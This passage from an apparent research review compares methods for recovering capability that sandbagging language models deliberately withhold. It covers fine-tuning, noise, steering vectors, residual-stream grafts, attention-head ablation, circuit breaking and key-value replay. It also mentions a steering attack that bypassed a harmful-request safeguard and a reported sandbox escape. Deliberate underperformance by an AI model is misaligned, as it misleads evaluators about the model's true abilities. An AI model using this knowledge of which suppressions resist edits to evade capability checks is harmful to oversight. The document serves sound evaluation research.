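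| Method | Locked, base | Locked, instruct | Circuit-broken, base | Circuit-broken, instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prefill | 57.0 | 50.3 | 60.8 | 25.4 |
| Five solved examples in the prompt | 57.8 | 51.4 | 26.8 | 28.1 |
| Fine-tuning small adapters | 39.2 ± 11.9 | 21.5 ± 11.0 | 55.2 ± 5.2 | 34.0 ± 10.6 |
| Fine-tuning all weights | 28.2 ± 17.1 | 17.8 ± 4.2 | 58.4 ± 2.3 | 29.4 ± 10.7 |

The results differ partly because Le and colleagues report the share of a performance gap recovered, while Niyigaba and colleagues report accuracy. A rough conversion treats the five-example score as the honest level and the score under noise, about 15.5%, as the locked level. By this measure, fine-tuning recovered between 6% and 56% of the gap on the two password-locked models, still far below the results of Le and colleagues.

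The number of demonstrations may explain much of the difference. Neither paper states how many produced these results, though Niyigaba and colleagues used four in their main experiments on prompted models. Tan and colleagues varied the number on three password-locked models of their own, training adapters and testing on new school science questions:

| Model | Honest accuracy | 4 examples | 10 examples | 40 examples |
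|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 77% | 95% | 95% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 57% | 82% | 91% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 20% | 30% | 70% |

The Mistral model needed by far the most examples. Niyigaba and colleagues tested only Mistral models for this comparison, while Le and colleagues tested eleven models, none of them a Mistral. Model family alone does not explain the problem, because a Mistral that Tan and colleagues had prompted to sandbag reached 71% with four examples.

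With small training sets, the outcome also depends on chance. When Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of a prompted Qwen3-32B on four examples, its accuracy on ARC-Challenge averaged 77% with a standard deviation of 32 points. With sixteen examples, it averaged 92% with a standard deviation of 1 point. The large spread on the locked base Mistral suggests that some runs also came much closer than others to unlocking it.

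A second possible cause is that the demonstrations came from MMLU rather than from the kind of questions used for the locks, a mismatch that may also have hampered the noise tests. If the models already answered the MMLU questions correctly, training on them would have had little effect on the lock, as with Oak and the reasoning tasks. But the five solved examples in the prompt also came from MMLU and raised accuracy to more than 50%, so MMLU examples were relevant enough to unlock the models, even though training on them usually did not.

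Full fine-tuning may have made poor use of the four demonstrations. It adjusts billions of weights and can fit four answers in many ways that leave the lock in place. With the same number of demonstrations, Niyigaba and colleagues reached 52% on both locked models by training only a few parameters in selected attention heads. The comparison is not quite fair, because Niyigaba and colleagues' method starts with those heads switched off, which may already have weakened the lock.

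Le and colleagues recovered at most 19% of the gap by fine-tuning circuit-broken models that they built themselves. Niyigaba and colleagues fine-tuned the released base version and raised it to 58%, close to its best score with prompting. Each team succeeded where the other had trouble, so differences between the models or the training examples probably matter more than the general strength of the training.

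Researchers could separate these explanations by fine-tuning the released Mistral models on 4, 40 and 400 examples, once with MMLU questions and once with the kind of questions used for the lock. Until someone does, a developer with only a few demonstrations should not assume that fine-tuning has recovered a model's full performance.

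## Whether recovery holds when the model must write out a whole solution

In most of the recoveries described so far, the model's answer is a single letter. For a program or a proof, the edit has to keep working while the model writes, and far fewer experiments have measured that.

### What a one-letter score leaves out

In a forced-choice test, an edit has to influence only one decision, but when the model writes a 400-token program, the suppression can return at any token. An edit at five layers then has to change 2,000 vectors. These changed vectors affect later tokens through attention, so small distortions can build up.

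Suppose that an edit keeps the model working honestly at 97% of the steps in a solution, that the solution has 20 steps, and that one lapse ruins it. If the steps are independent, the chance of a correct solution is

0.97²⁰ ≈ 0.54

The assumption that steps fail independently may not hold for real solutions. The edit might work from start to finish on 97% of problems and fail completely on the other 3%, in which case the model would solve 97% at any length. The model might also correct some of its own mistakes. If it corrected half of them, the figure would be 0.985²⁰, or about 74%. The edit could also become less reliable as the text grows, since each new token depends on activations that the edit has already changed. A score of 97% on one-letter answers is compatible with all of these possibilities.

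Forced choice also hides damage to the text a model generates. Suppose an edited model assigns logits of 2, 5, 1 and 0 to the letters A to D, and 9 to a meaningless token. The scorer compares only the letters and records B. If the model had to write its answer, it would write B less than 2% of the time.

The choice of score can affect which steering method looks better. *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors* compares two ways of finding influential steering vectors on questions about advanced-AI risks. They nearly tied when scored on first-token logits, but one did modestly better when a language model judged the generated text. The paper also reports that effective steering is easiest to find on prompts with "decision forks". A multiple-choice question has such a fork by design, while a long solution may spread its choices over many small steps.

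Some edits designed for one-letter answers would need changes to work on longer text. Niyigaba and colleagues switch off selected attention heads only at the last token of the prompt. This is enough for a multiple-choice question, because the answer letter comes from that position. In a longer reply, the heads would be active again for every later token unless the researchers repeated the edit. *Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) treats behaviour spread over a long response as a separate problem and introduces a procedure for choosing where to intervene.

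### Random noise and written mathematics

Greenblatt and colleagues' locked mathematics model is a good test because it has to write out its working. It scores 65% with the password and 3% without it on MATH, a collection of competition problems for school students. In 2025 a researcher added random vectors to the locked model's activations while it worked on 32 of these problems.

The result depended on the sampling temperature. At temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, noise brought no improvement. At temperature 1, where the model samples from its full probability distribution, the best of 100 random vectors brought a small improvement.

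Even that gain may be partly luck. Suppose the vectors had no effect and the model solved each problem 3% of the time. With one independent attempt per problem, a typical vector would get one answer right out of 32, but the best of 100 vectors would have a 78% chance of getting at least four right, a score of 12.5% or more.

With the password present, accuracy hardly fell until the noise passed a threshold, which was lower at deeper layers. Across a range of noise strengths, the model therefore kept its mathematical ability but still suppressed it without the password. This contradicts the main assumption behind noise injection, that noise disrupts suppression before it disrupts ability.

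A small gain could still be valuable if training amplified it. The researcher tested this by repeating the expert iteration of Greenblatt and colleagues, which trains the model on its own best attempts, but adding noise while the model made its attempts. When tested without noise on 100 problems, the resulting models were not clearly better than those trained in the usual way, whichever layer had received the noise. One likely reason is that only the best vectors had helped. If a typical vector does nothing, most noisy attempts are as poor as the ordinary ones, and the model has few extra correct solutions to learn from.

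Noise did help when the sandbagging came from a prompt. The researcher told Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer sums like a small child who cannot count. Noise clearly improved its answers when it had to reply at once, but helped only moderately when it could write out its reasoning. When it could reason, the model often ignored the instruction and worked step by step, which left less accuracy to recover. Short answers showed the same contrast between prompts and trained locks.

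### Searching for influential vectors

Random vectors may fail because a transformer mostly dampens them. The effect of adding an arbitrary direction at one layer usually fades over the next few layers. Deep causal transcoding, a method from 2024, searches for directions whose effects last. It does not need correct answers or examples of honest work.

The method compares two layers, for example layers 10 and 20. The researcher adds a vector *R*θ at layer 10, where θ has length 1 and *R* sets the strength, and measures how the activations at layer 20 change. Averaged over token positions and a few prompts, this change is Δ(θ). The method then approximates Δ(θ) as a sum of simple effects:

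Δ(θ) ≈ Σ αᵢ (exp(*v*ᵢ·θ) − 1) *u*ᵢ

Each term links a direction *v*ᵢ at layer 10 to a direction *u*ᵢ at layer 20, and αᵢ sets the size of the effect. If θ is at right angles to *v*ᵢ, the dot product is 0, so exp(0) − 1 is 0 and the term vanishes. The more θ points along *v*ᵢ, the further layer 20 moves along *u*ᵢ.

To find the pairs, the researcher starts from a rough estimate and repeats three steps:

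1. Make the *v* vectors perpendicular to each other, so that they do not all converge on the same effect.
2. Calculate how each *u* and *v* should change to make the effect at layer 20 larger.
3. Replace each vector with the direction of that change, rescaled to length 1.

After ten rounds, this gives 512 candidate steering vectors. In a locked model, switching between imitating a weak mathematician and working at full ability should strongly affect later layers, so one of the candidates may cause this switch.

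The developer of the method applied it to the same locked mathematics model. Eight MATH problems served to find the vectors, 32 to choose the best of the 512, and 100 to test it. Accuracy rose from 3% to 23%. With 65% as the honest score, that is a recovery of

*R* = (23 − 3) / (65 − 3) ≈ 0.32

With 100 problems, the margin of error on the 23% is about 8 points either way, so the gain is too large to be chance. One fixed vector had restored part of a skill that takes many written steps to use.

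The search for vectors needs no labels, but choosing the best one took 32 problems with known answers. Greenblatt and colleagues often recovered most of the hidden performance by fine-tuning on only one demonstration. However, a demonstration has to include the working, while choosing a vector requires only final answers.

A score of 23% could arise in two ways. The vector might keep the model honest at most steps but not all of them. If it worked at 95% of steps in a 20-step solution, and the steps were independent, the model would solve about

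0.65 × 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.23

of the problems. Alternatively, the vector might fully unlock about a third of the problems that the model can solve and do nothing for the rest. These explanations have different practical consequences. In the first case, recovery would fall further on longer problems. In the second, another of the 512 vectors might unlock a different third, and a user with an automatic checker could try them all. Plotting recovery against the length of the solution, and counting the problems that at least one vector solves, would help to tell them apart.

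The developer also tried the method on a version of Mistral-7B trained with circuit breaking to produce gibberish when asked for something harmful. One vector, at four times the calibrated strength, made the model reply fluently. A classifier classified 62% of its replies as carrying out the harmful request, compared with 6.2% for an earlier attack on the activations. A steering vector can therefore restore long, readable text even in a model trained not to produce it. However, the classifier measured only compliance, so some of the compliant replies may still have been wrong.

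Tan and colleagues describe a 2026 successor by Mack, Panickssery and Turner that also recovers hidden ability in locked models. It replaces the fixed vector with small changes to the weights of the attention layers. Each change, called a rank-one adapter, turns a weight matrix *W* into *W* + *uv*ᵀ. For an input *x*, the layer's output changes by

(*v*·*x*) *u*

The size of an adapter's change depends on its input *x*, so it can act strongly at some tokens and hardly at all at others, whereas a steering vector adds the same amount at every token. This should help in a long solution, where the suppression may be active only at certain points.

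Steering vectors can also be fitted directly to finished solutions. Sinii and colleagues (2025), cited in Tan and colleagues' paper on Activation Flow, kept a model's weights fixed and trained one vector per layer by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct answers to math problems. On a locked model, this method would have the same problem as expert iteration, because there would be too few correct solutions to reward.

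### Grafts on locked programs

Le and colleagues got the best results for an activation edit on generated work. They tested their graft on MBPP, a benchmark of short Python problems for beginners. They trained each model to write the reference solution when the password was present and to imitate TinyLlama-1.1B, a much weaker model, when it was absent. A program counted as correct only if it passed the benchmark's tests.

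The researchers found the withholding direction for programs by having the model read finished solutions and recording its activations at the solution tokens as well as at the end of the prompt. They then applied the graft at every position while the model wrote. The table gives recovery as a percentage of the gap, with standard deviations over three locks, except for StarCoder2-7B, which had only one. The last column shows how many points the model lost when the graft was applied with the password present.

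| Model | Gap (points) | Graft | Ablation | Loss with password (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | 39 | 99 ± 11 | 92 ± 19 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 58 | 92 ± 3 | 51 ± 43 | 4 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 24 | 105 ± 6 | 95 ± 5 | −1 |
| StarCoder2-7B | 38 | 82 | 79 | 12 |
| Qwen3-4B | 44 | 39 ± 14 | 19 ± 24 | 22 |

On the first three models, which specialize in code, the graft recovered 92% to 105% of the gap and did little or no harm. A random direction recovered about 0%. The recovery is unlikely to be an artefact of scoring, because a program with damaged syntax would fail its tests. The results also suggest that small lapses don't add up over a whole program. If a program took 20 independent steps, the edit would have to work 99.6% of the time at each step to recover 92%. The graft seems to have switched each model to its stronger way of programming for the whole reply.

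In Qwen3-4B, a general model, the graft recovered only 39% of the 44 points lost to the lock. This gain of 17 points left the locked model 27 points below its honest score. However, the same graft lowered the score by 22 points when the password was present, so the grafted model performed almost equally badly with or without the password. The lock may have lost most of its effect while the graft damaged the model's programming ability. Measured against the damaged model's score, the graft closed 17 of 22 points, or about 77% of the gap, though this is a rough estimate given how much recovery varied between the three locks. StarCoder2-7B fits the same explanation. It ended about 7 points short of its honest score, and the graft lowered its score by 12 points when the password was present.

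If side effects are the main problem, a more precise edit might do better on these models. The graft may do some of its damage by writing the same value at every token. In an honest run, the coordinate presumably varies from token to token, and some of this variation may carry information the model needs to write code.

Le and colleagues acknowledge that these locks may be easy to remove. Ablation alone recovered more than 90% of the gap on two of the code models, so moving the coordinate part of the way was enough. Nobody had tested the graft on a harder code lock, and Hofstätter and colleagues' finding that only fine-tuning worked came from different models. The solutions are also short, often a single function. The method needs finished programs to compute the direction, and a developer who has them could instead use them as demonstrations for fine-tuning.

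### Suppression spread over the text

A model that imitates a weak programmer differs from a strong one at many points in a program, so an average over tokens picks up the difference. Sandbagging can be much more local. A model could set up a calculation correctly, carry it out for several lines and then get one sign wrong. Suppose that the coordinate along some direction shifts by 40 at that token and nowhere else. In a 400-token solution, the average shifts by only

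40 / 400 = 0.1

Ordinary differences between texts could easily hide a shift of that size. The last token of the prompt may show nothing if the model has not yet selected where to introduce an error.

Le and colleagues ran into this kind of problem when they used reinforcement learning to train a model to sandbag in free generation. Their earlier reinforcement-trained models had answered with a letter, and the graft recovered at least 95% of the gap. In the new model, the suppression was spread across the generated tokens rather than located at a single answer token. In three of four usable training runs, no graft that kept the text fluent recovered the performance. In the fourth, a graft at one layer recovered it.

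The evidence comes from only four runs, and the failures apply only to the grafts that the researchers tried. A direction computed from the tokens of the reply, as in the programming tests, might have worked better. Still, this is the most worrying result for anyone who hopes to use activation edits on real work, because the edit that had worked on similar models stopped working when the answers became free text.

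Steering can work even when a model reasons at length. In the *Strategic Dishonesty* experiment, it cut QwQ-32B's deliberate errors on school mathematics to 5%. But QwQ-32B was prompted to answer wrongly, whereas the reinforcement-trained model had no such instruction.

### Checking that the text makes sense

Le and colleagues also show how much a score based on one-letter answers can overstate recovery. They applied the graft to the circuit-broken model that Hofstätter and colleagues released. Because of its training, that model's internal states are disturbed again on every pass through the network.

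| Score | Recovery |
|---|---|
| Forced choice | 89% |
| Answer taken from generated text | 94–99% |
| Answer taken from generated text, which must also be coherent | 35% |

The graft made the model give the right letter, but in the middle of a reply that often made no sense. The replies had a coherence score of 0.45, compared with about 1.0 when the password was present. The researchers noticed this only when they looked beyond the model's written answer to the rest of the text. Such a reply is enough for a capability test, but a model in this state could not write a working program.

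The released password-locked models without circuit breaking passed the same check. Their performance recovered when they generated answers, and their text stayed as coherent as with the password. Four of the researchers' own models, locked on multiple-choice questions, recovered 93% to 101% of their performance when they wrote their answers, so the forced-choice results on ordinary locks were not misleading. The researchers could not properly test coherence on these four because the models write a letter and then repeat themselves even without edits.

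A coherence check can catch an edit that garbles the model's text, but it misses one that leaves the text fluent and the suppression in place. A sandbagging model's answers are already coherent because they are meant to look like real attempts. Running a program against tests catches both failures, so the MBPP results are better evidence of useful work than any coherence score.

### How hard the tested tasks are

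Competition problems for school students and beginner-level Python functions are small tasks compared with the work developers give models in late 2026. The withheld skill was also modest, since the locked mathematics model solved only 65% of its problems with the password. Tan and colleagues begin their paper with an incident from July 2026, in which OpenAI models escaped a sandboxed cybersecurity evaluation and gained access to part of Hugging Face's production systems. Breaking into a company's systems, like doing a security review or a research project, takes a long series of actions, each of which depends on the results of earlier ones.

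An edit that is reliable enough for a short function can be too unreliable for a 200-step task. If the edit works at 97% of steps and the steps are independent, the chance of completing all 200 without a lapse is about 0.2%. At 99.7%, the chance is about 55%. Real completion rates may be higher, because agents can often notice a failed action and try again. They may be lower if the suppression returns whenever the model rereads something that suggests an evaluation, such as the name of a test file.

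Le and colleagues note that they did not test open-ended generation. *Propensities Please* does study sandbagging on agent tasks, using data analysis for its harmless questions. The researchers train the model on synthetic documents that support the claim that these tasks test a dangerous capability, then measure whether it does worse. They aim to show a tendency to sandbag, but the same setting could also be used to test whether an edit recovers the lost performance.

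### An experiment that could settle the dispute

The existing results differ in model, task, lock and edit all at once, so they cannot show whether length is what makes recovery fail. A decisive experiment would vary the length and hold the rest constant. It could use one strong open-weight model and the same underlying skill at four lengths:

- choosing the correct output of a function from four options
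- writing the function
- repairing a fault in a small project
- completing an agent task that takes several hundred steps

A computer should be able to check every result. The researchers would suppress the skill in three ways: with a password lock, with reinforcement learning on freely written answers, and with a prompt that gives the model a reason to underperform. They would fit each edit on separate tasks and then leave it unchanged. For comparison, they would fine-tune the model on the same finished solutions used to fit the edit, and test random edits of equal size. They would also apply every edit to the honest model.

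The views predict different outcomes. If changing one direction switches the model back to full effort, *R* should stay close to 1 at every length. If the suppression returns at some steps, *R* should fall as tasks get longer, while the edited honest model keeps its score. If steps were independent and each 97% reliable, *R* would be 0.54 at 20 steps and 0.05 at 100. If the edit damages the text, the edited honest model's score should fall too. The case for training would be strongest if only the fine-tuned models kept *R* near 1 on the agent tasks. To support the case for noise, random edits would have to beat the locked score on fresh problems, without anyone picking the best draw afterwards.

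The short tasks would not need many problems. With 200 problems at each length and a gap of 50 points, the standard error of *R* is about 0.09, which is small enough to tell 0.54 from 0.97. The agent tasks would use most of the compute, because each of the 200 has to run under every combination of lock and edit.

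## Where in the network an edit works, and which kinds of suppression resist it

A graft can restore nearly all of a model's accuracy at one layer and none of it a few layers earlier or later. According to Tan and colleagues, this is because some layers produce the signal to hold back and a later layer uses it, so an edit has to fall between the two.

### Writing and reading the signal

At each layer, Tan and colleagues split the residual-stream vector at the last token of the prompt into two parts:

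*h* = *s* × *v* + rest

Here *v* is the withholding direction, *s* is the coordinate along it, and "rest" is everything else, including the information about the question. In their account, a sandbagging run has three stages:

1. Early layers detect the condition for holding back, such as a missing password or a notice of an evaluation, and write a held-back value into *s*.
2. A later layer reads *s* together with the rest of the vector, and writes an answer into the rest.
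3. The remaining layers carry that answer to the output, and *s* no longer affects it.

A graft changes only *s*, so a single graft can restore the answer only if it comes after the last write and before the first reading. Tan and colleagues call this span the window.

One of their password-locked Llama-3-8B models, which has 32 layers, shows the pattern well. The strongest write was at layer 15, and the answer seemed to form at about layer 22. The account predicts a different result for each of these grafts:

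- **After layer 12, too early.** The graft sets *s* to the honest value. The prompt still has no password, so layers 13 to 15 write the held-back value again. Layer 22 reads it, and the model gives a wrong letter.
- **After layer 17, in time.** No later layer changes *s* back before layer 22 reads it, so the model gives the right letter.
- **After layer 25, too late.** The coordinate is now honest, but the wrong letter is already in the rest of the vector and passes to the output.

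Grafts at layers 15 to 20 each recovered at least 70% of the gap, while grafts at every other layer tested recovered less than that.

The account also allows for models with no window. Layers may keep writing the signal *s* after it is first read, so one graft is not enough because every layer that reads *s* needs an honest value. Or a single layer may write *s* and choose the answer in the same step, leaving no point between them for a graft.

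### How well the window predicts success

To locate the writing, Tan and colleagues measured how much each layer contributes to *s* in a locked run. To locate the answer, they compared the vectors of different questions, ignoring *s*:

ratio = average distance between questions given the same letter / average distance between questions given different letters

A ratio near 1 means the vectors contain no trace of the answer. The ratio falls when vectors for questions with the same answer letter begin to cluster. The researchers took the largest drop between consecutive layers as the point where the answer forms.

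Editing one layer was enough in 28 of the 33 sandbagging models, and the median recovery over all 33 was 96%. The table gives the number of successes for each of the three base models, with the median recovery in brackets.

| Base model | Prompted | Password-locked | Reinforcement-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 of 1 (90%) | 4 of 5 (92%) | 4 of 5 (93%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 1 of 1 (92%) | 5 of 5 (100%) | 5 of 5 (99%) |
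| Mistral-7B | 1 of 1 (85%) | 3 of 5 (85%) | 4 of 5 (96%) |

Across the 33 models, the layer with the strongest write correlated at 0.84 with the best layer for a graft. In the median case, a graft worked best one layer after the strongest write. This is good evidence for the first edge of the window, because the researchers measured the writes without making any edit.

The evidence for the second edge is weaker. In 13 of the 28 successes, a graft still worked at some layer after the point where the answer seemed to have formed. The clearest exceptions are three of the password-locked Mistral models, in which only grafts at layers 27 to 30 worked, at least 11 layers after the estimated point.

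The way the researchers trained these locks may explain this. Tan and colleagues report in their follow-up, *Activation Flow*, that the target without the password was always the letter after the correct one, with A following D. Questions with the same correct letter therefore also have the same wrong letter. Their vectors could cluster as soon as the model worked out the correct letter, even if a much later layer replaced it with the wrong one. In these Mistral models, the strongest writes were also at layers 27 to 30, so the replacement may happen there. A lock trained on randomly chosen wrong letters would test this, because the correct letter would no longer determine the wrong one.

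### What happened in the failures

Two of the five failures are cases where the account predicts no window. In a reinforcement-trained Qwen model, writing of the signal peaked at layer 24 and continued to layer 26, while the answer formed at about layer 24. One graft recovered 44% of the gap, five grafts recovered 76%, and grafting every layer in the upper two thirds of the network recovered 95%. This result is expected if several layers read the signal and each needs an honest value.

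In a password-locked Mistral model, the answer formed gradually over about fifteen layers, and those layers also made small writes. Even grafts at every layer in the upper two thirds recovered only 16%. Tan and colleagues conclude that each layer wrote a little of the signal and determined a little of the answer, so there was no point between the two steps where a graft could work.

*Activation Flow* complicates that conclusion, because this was one of the two locks that Tan and colleagues later opened with a direction fitted to known answers. Editing one layer raised accuracy from 2% to 72%, compared with 91% when the model was honest. This edit may have pushed the model towards correct letters without changing the mechanism that suppresses them.

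Two other failures, a Qwen and a Mistral password lock, fit the account poorly. No single graft along the honest direction worked on either model, even though their strongest writes were at layers 9 and 10 and their answers formed at about layer 19, which should have left a wide window. Smaller writes after the strongest one might have restored the signal, but a new direction unlocked the Qwen model too, raising its accuracy to 82%.

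The researchers trained that Qwen model and four others in the same way, but with different random seeds. After a graft fitted on 40 questions, the other four scored between 84% and 95%, while this one scored 1%. A developer therefore cannot assume that an edit that unlocks one model will unlock another trained the same way.

### A few layers or all of them

If one graft is not enough, the obvious remedy is to graft every layer. Le and colleagues found that a few well-chosen layers work better. They start with no grafts and try each layer in turn. They keep the one that brings the model's answer probabilities closest to the honest ones, then repeat the search until they have five. They measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

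Σ *p*(honest) × log [*p*(honest) / *p*(grafted)]

The sum runs over the possible answers and is zero when the two distributions match. The search needs honest runs for comparison but no answer key. The table gives recovery as a percentage of the gap for edits that use the same directions and differ only in their layers.

| Test model | Five chosen layers | Five random layers | About 23 layers | Five worst layers |
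|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, password-locked | 97 | 75 | 75 | 0 |
| Llama-3-8B, password-locked | 100 | 74 | 45 | 33 |
| Qwen2.5-14B, password-locked | 99 | 82 | 95 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, prompted | 103 | 81 | 90 | −40 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, prompted | 80 | 35 | 53 | −1 |

Grafting all the layers probably does harm because each graft writes the same value along the grafted direction for every question, which erases any useful variation there. The loss grows with the number of layers. Tan and colleagues saw the same effect in 11 of their 33 models. In two password-locked Qwen models, recovery fell from about 100% with one layer to 44% and 57% with all layers. But the reinforcement-trained Qwen model with late writes needed many layers, so no fixed number suits every model.

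The best layer also depends somewhat on the task. Tan and colleagues chose layers using ARC-Easy, then reused them on OpenBookQA, another set of science questions. The number of models that passed fell from 28 to 25 out of 33, and median recovery fell to 82%. In each of the three new failures, a different layer still recovered at least 84%.

Edits can also work at layers other than the chosen ones. In the password-locked models, five random layers recovered at least about three quarters of the gap. When Le and colleagues ran the whole procedure on only five pairs of honest and held-back examples, it selected layers that overlapped by about 40% with the usual set and worked equally well. A successful graft therefore shows one place where an edit can work, but there may be others.

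### Weakened links between attention heads

Niyigaba and colleagues look for sandbagging in the relations between attention heads instead of in one direction of the residual stream. A head is one of the parallel units in a layer's attention component, and a large model has thousands of them. The researchers borrowed their approach from neuroscience, where scientists treat brain regions as linked when their activity rises and falls together.

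They ran their four models, which have 20 to 70 billion parameters, on 400 questions, once with an honest prompt and once with the sandbagging prompt. For each head, they recorded the output at the last token of the prompt. They then calculated how closely every pair of heads varied together across the questions:

similarity = −½ Σ log(1 − ρ²)

Each ρ is a correlation between a weighted combination of one head's numbers and a weighted combination of the other's. A correlation of 0.5 adds 0.14 to the sum and one of 0.9 adds 0.83, so strong correlations count for much more.

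The researchers chose the heads to switch off as follows:

1. Link the most similar 25% of pairs in each condition.
2. Sort the heads into groups using honest runs only, and keep the same groups for both conditions.
3. For each head, calculate the share of all other heads that are in its group and linked to it.
4. Within each group, select the heads whose share falls most under sandbagging, taking more heads from larger groups.

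On average, this share fell under sandbagging in all four models with each of four grouping methods, by 0.3 to 1.7 percentage points. With one method, for example, it fell from 7.0% to 5.9% in Mistral-24B. Rewording the honest prompt changed the share by at most 0.24 points, so different wording alone does not explain the fall.

*From Probe Readouts to Full Task Performance in Sandbagging Models* switches off a head by setting its output to zero at the last token of the prompt. The table compares the selected heads with equal numbers of random heads. The starting accuracies are the same as in the noise tests.

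| Model and benchmark | Before (%) | Random heads off (%) | Selected heads off (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-24B, MMLU | 24.3 | 22.4 | 53.0 |
| Mistral-24B, WMDP | 24.8 | 22.2 | 45.5 |
| Mistral-24B, ARC-Challenge | 16.5 | 14.1 | 60.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, MMLU | 27.3 | 27.1 | 64.8 |
| Qwen3-32B, WMDP | 30.3 | 28.1 | 61.3 |
| Qwen3-32B, ARC-Challenge | 17.8 | 16.9 | 81.5 |

These gains are too large to come from guessing. In the other two models, GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.3-70B, turning off the selected heads also gave higher MMLU accuracy than the average for every control. The controls included turning off random heads from the same layers and random heads with similar numbers of links. For Llama, the effect was largest when the prompt also contained five solved examples. MMLU accuracy was 20% with the examples alone, 25% with random heads also turned off, and 47% with the selected heads turned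 off instead.

The same edits lowered the honest models' MMLU scores by at most 1.25 points. A separate test on all 13,228 MMLU test questions showed a smaller benefit for Mistral-24B, between 12 and 18 points depending on which of three similarity measures the researchers used to choose the heads. This test gives a more reliable estimate of the size of the effect. The researchers got a different set of heads with each measure, and all three sets helped.

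The experiment shows that the selected heads matter. It does not show that weaker links cause the sandbagging, and Niyigaba and colleagues do not claim that they do. An instruction earlier in the prompt can reach the last token only through attention, so some of these heads may just carry the instruction to underperform. Switching them off would then keep the instruction from reaching the rest of the network.

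This is compatible with Tan and colleagues' account, in which some part of the network has to write the held-back value. As Niyigaba and colleagues switched off more of the selected heads, the residual stream moved further along the direction from sandbagging to honest activations, and accuracy rose. Switching off random heads with outputs of similar size had little effect on either. The selected heads may therefore help write the held-back value, although the movement could also be a side effect.

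Switching off attention heads helped the password-locked mathematics model from Greenblatt and colleagues much less. The model reached only 11% this way, compared with 65% when given the password.

### How circuit breaking changes the whole state

Circuit breaking was the one kind of suppression that defeated single-layer grafts every time. Tan and colleagues start with an ordinary password lock and train it further to minimize

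α × average of max(0, cos(*h*, *h*₀)) without the password + average of |*h* − *h*₀|² with the password

Here *h* is the new model's residual-stream vector and *h*₀ is the original lock's vector for the same text. The averages are over all tokens and the middle layers (30% to 80% of the network's depth). The weight α balances the two terms.

The second term keeps the vectors unchanged when the password is present. The first pushes them away from their old directions when it is absent, and reaches zero once they are at right angles or beyond. If an original vector were (4, 3), for example, a new vector of (−3, 4) would satisfy it, because

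4 × (−3) + 3 × 4 = 0

A graft cannot repair this change. In Qwen2.5-7B, it corrects one coordinate and leaves the other 3,583 dimensions unchanged. The next layer then disrupts the whole vector again. In the window account's terms, every middle layer writes the signal and disturbs the answer in the same step.

The single-layer graft failed on all 15 circuit-broken models that Tan and colleagues built, with a median recovery of 2%. Le and colleagues' five-layer grafts also failed on their own circuit-broken models, with an average recovery of −11%, compared with 99% for the same procedure on the plain lock.

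The skill survives circuit breaking. With the password, the circuit-broken models of Le and colleagues scored within 4 points of the original model, and removing the small adapter that contained the circuit breaking restored the ordinary password lock. But a circuit-broken model may not work out the answer at all while it is locked. Without the password, Tan and colleagues' ordinary password-locked models scored at most 4%, well below chance, so they were still finding the right letter and avoiding it. Their circuit-broken models scored 20% to 33%, about what guessing would give, and six of them gave the same letter for every question.

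Le and colleagues also tried a more flexible edit, fitting a map at each layer that predicts the honest, unlocked vector from all the coordinates of the locked one. The predictions were close, with an error of 0.14 overall and 0.01 along the withholding direction (0 would be exact), but the edit recovered at most 2% of the gap.

"From Probe Readouts to Full Task Performance in Sandbagging Models" concludes that later layers undo any fixed edit made before them, because the rerouting acts again each time the network runs. Another possibility, consistent with the error of 0.14, is that the map reproduced what honest vectors have in common but lost the small differences between questions that determine the answer. Copying the exact honest vector for each question into one middle layer would help distinguish these explanations. If later layers still ruined the answer, the rerouting would be the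 cause.

Prompting and fine-tuning at least partly unlocked the circuit-broken models that Hofstätter and colleagues released, so circuit breaking does not block every method. On the instruction-tuned version, Niyigaba and colleagues also reached 37% by switching off heads that had lost links, compared with 4% when they switched off the same number of heads chosen by how much their activations changed. Training a few parameters in the selected heads gave 39%.

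### Replaying the password's keys and values

Tan and colleagues unlocked their circuit-broken models by changing what attention reads. At each token, an attention head computes a query and compares it with a key from every earlier position. The better a key matches, the more weight the head gives to the value at that position. Software normally saves these keys and values to avoid recomputing them for every new token.

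Their method, called context grafting, uses those saved numbers:

1. Run the model once on the start of a prompt that contains the password, and save the keys and values at the password's positions in every layer.
2. Run the locked prompt without the password, but number the question's positions as if the password came before them.
3. In every layer, let the question's tokens attend to the saved keys and values as well as their own.

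The result has to match an honest run. At the first layer, the question's tokens start with the same vectors as in the honest run and attend to the same keys and values, so they produce the same output. The second layer then receives the same input, and so on through every layer to the final answer. The password-locked and circuit-broken models both recovered fully. Individual answers matched the honest run on 98% to 100% of questions, with the mismatches caused by rounding in the computer's arithmetic.

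This method gives every layer the password's keys and values, so the rerouting never starts, whereas a graft on the residual stream tries to repair a state that is already disturbed. But supplying the password's keys and values only recreates an honest condition, and the researchers could have got the same answers by typing the password.

The true password was "DEPLOYMENT-7731" between two vertical bars. Keys and values saved from a version with the digits changed to 0000 still gave about 100% recovery, and so did those from "GALVANIZE-9137" between the same bars. Those from the correct password without the bars gave only 60% to 70%. Those from only the first part of the password also recovered some of the gap, and longer parts recovered more.

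These locks therefore respond more to the general form of the password than to its exact text. This makes sense because the training examples contained either the correct password or none, so the models never had to reject a wrong one. An auditor who guessed the format could unlock them by typing a string of that form into the prompt, because this is equivalent to replaying the string's keys and values. A developer could probably prevent this by including wrong passwords in the training. Tan and colleagues did not test the method on the reinforcement-trained models, which have no password to replay.

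### Telling one switch from many

A successful edit does not show how many mechanisms suppress a skill. Two almost unrelated directions each unlocked some of Tan and colleagues' models, but both may have acted on the same later layer. In research on refusal, *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* also leaves open whether directions at right angles work through independent mechanisms. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found a core of features common to all kinds of refusal and others specific to each category.

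For sandbagging, researchers could apply two different edits, A and B, separately and together. Different arrangements should give different recoveries *R*, provided the edits do no damage:

| Arrangement | A alone | B alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| One switch that either edit can move | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Two switches, each able to suppress every answer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
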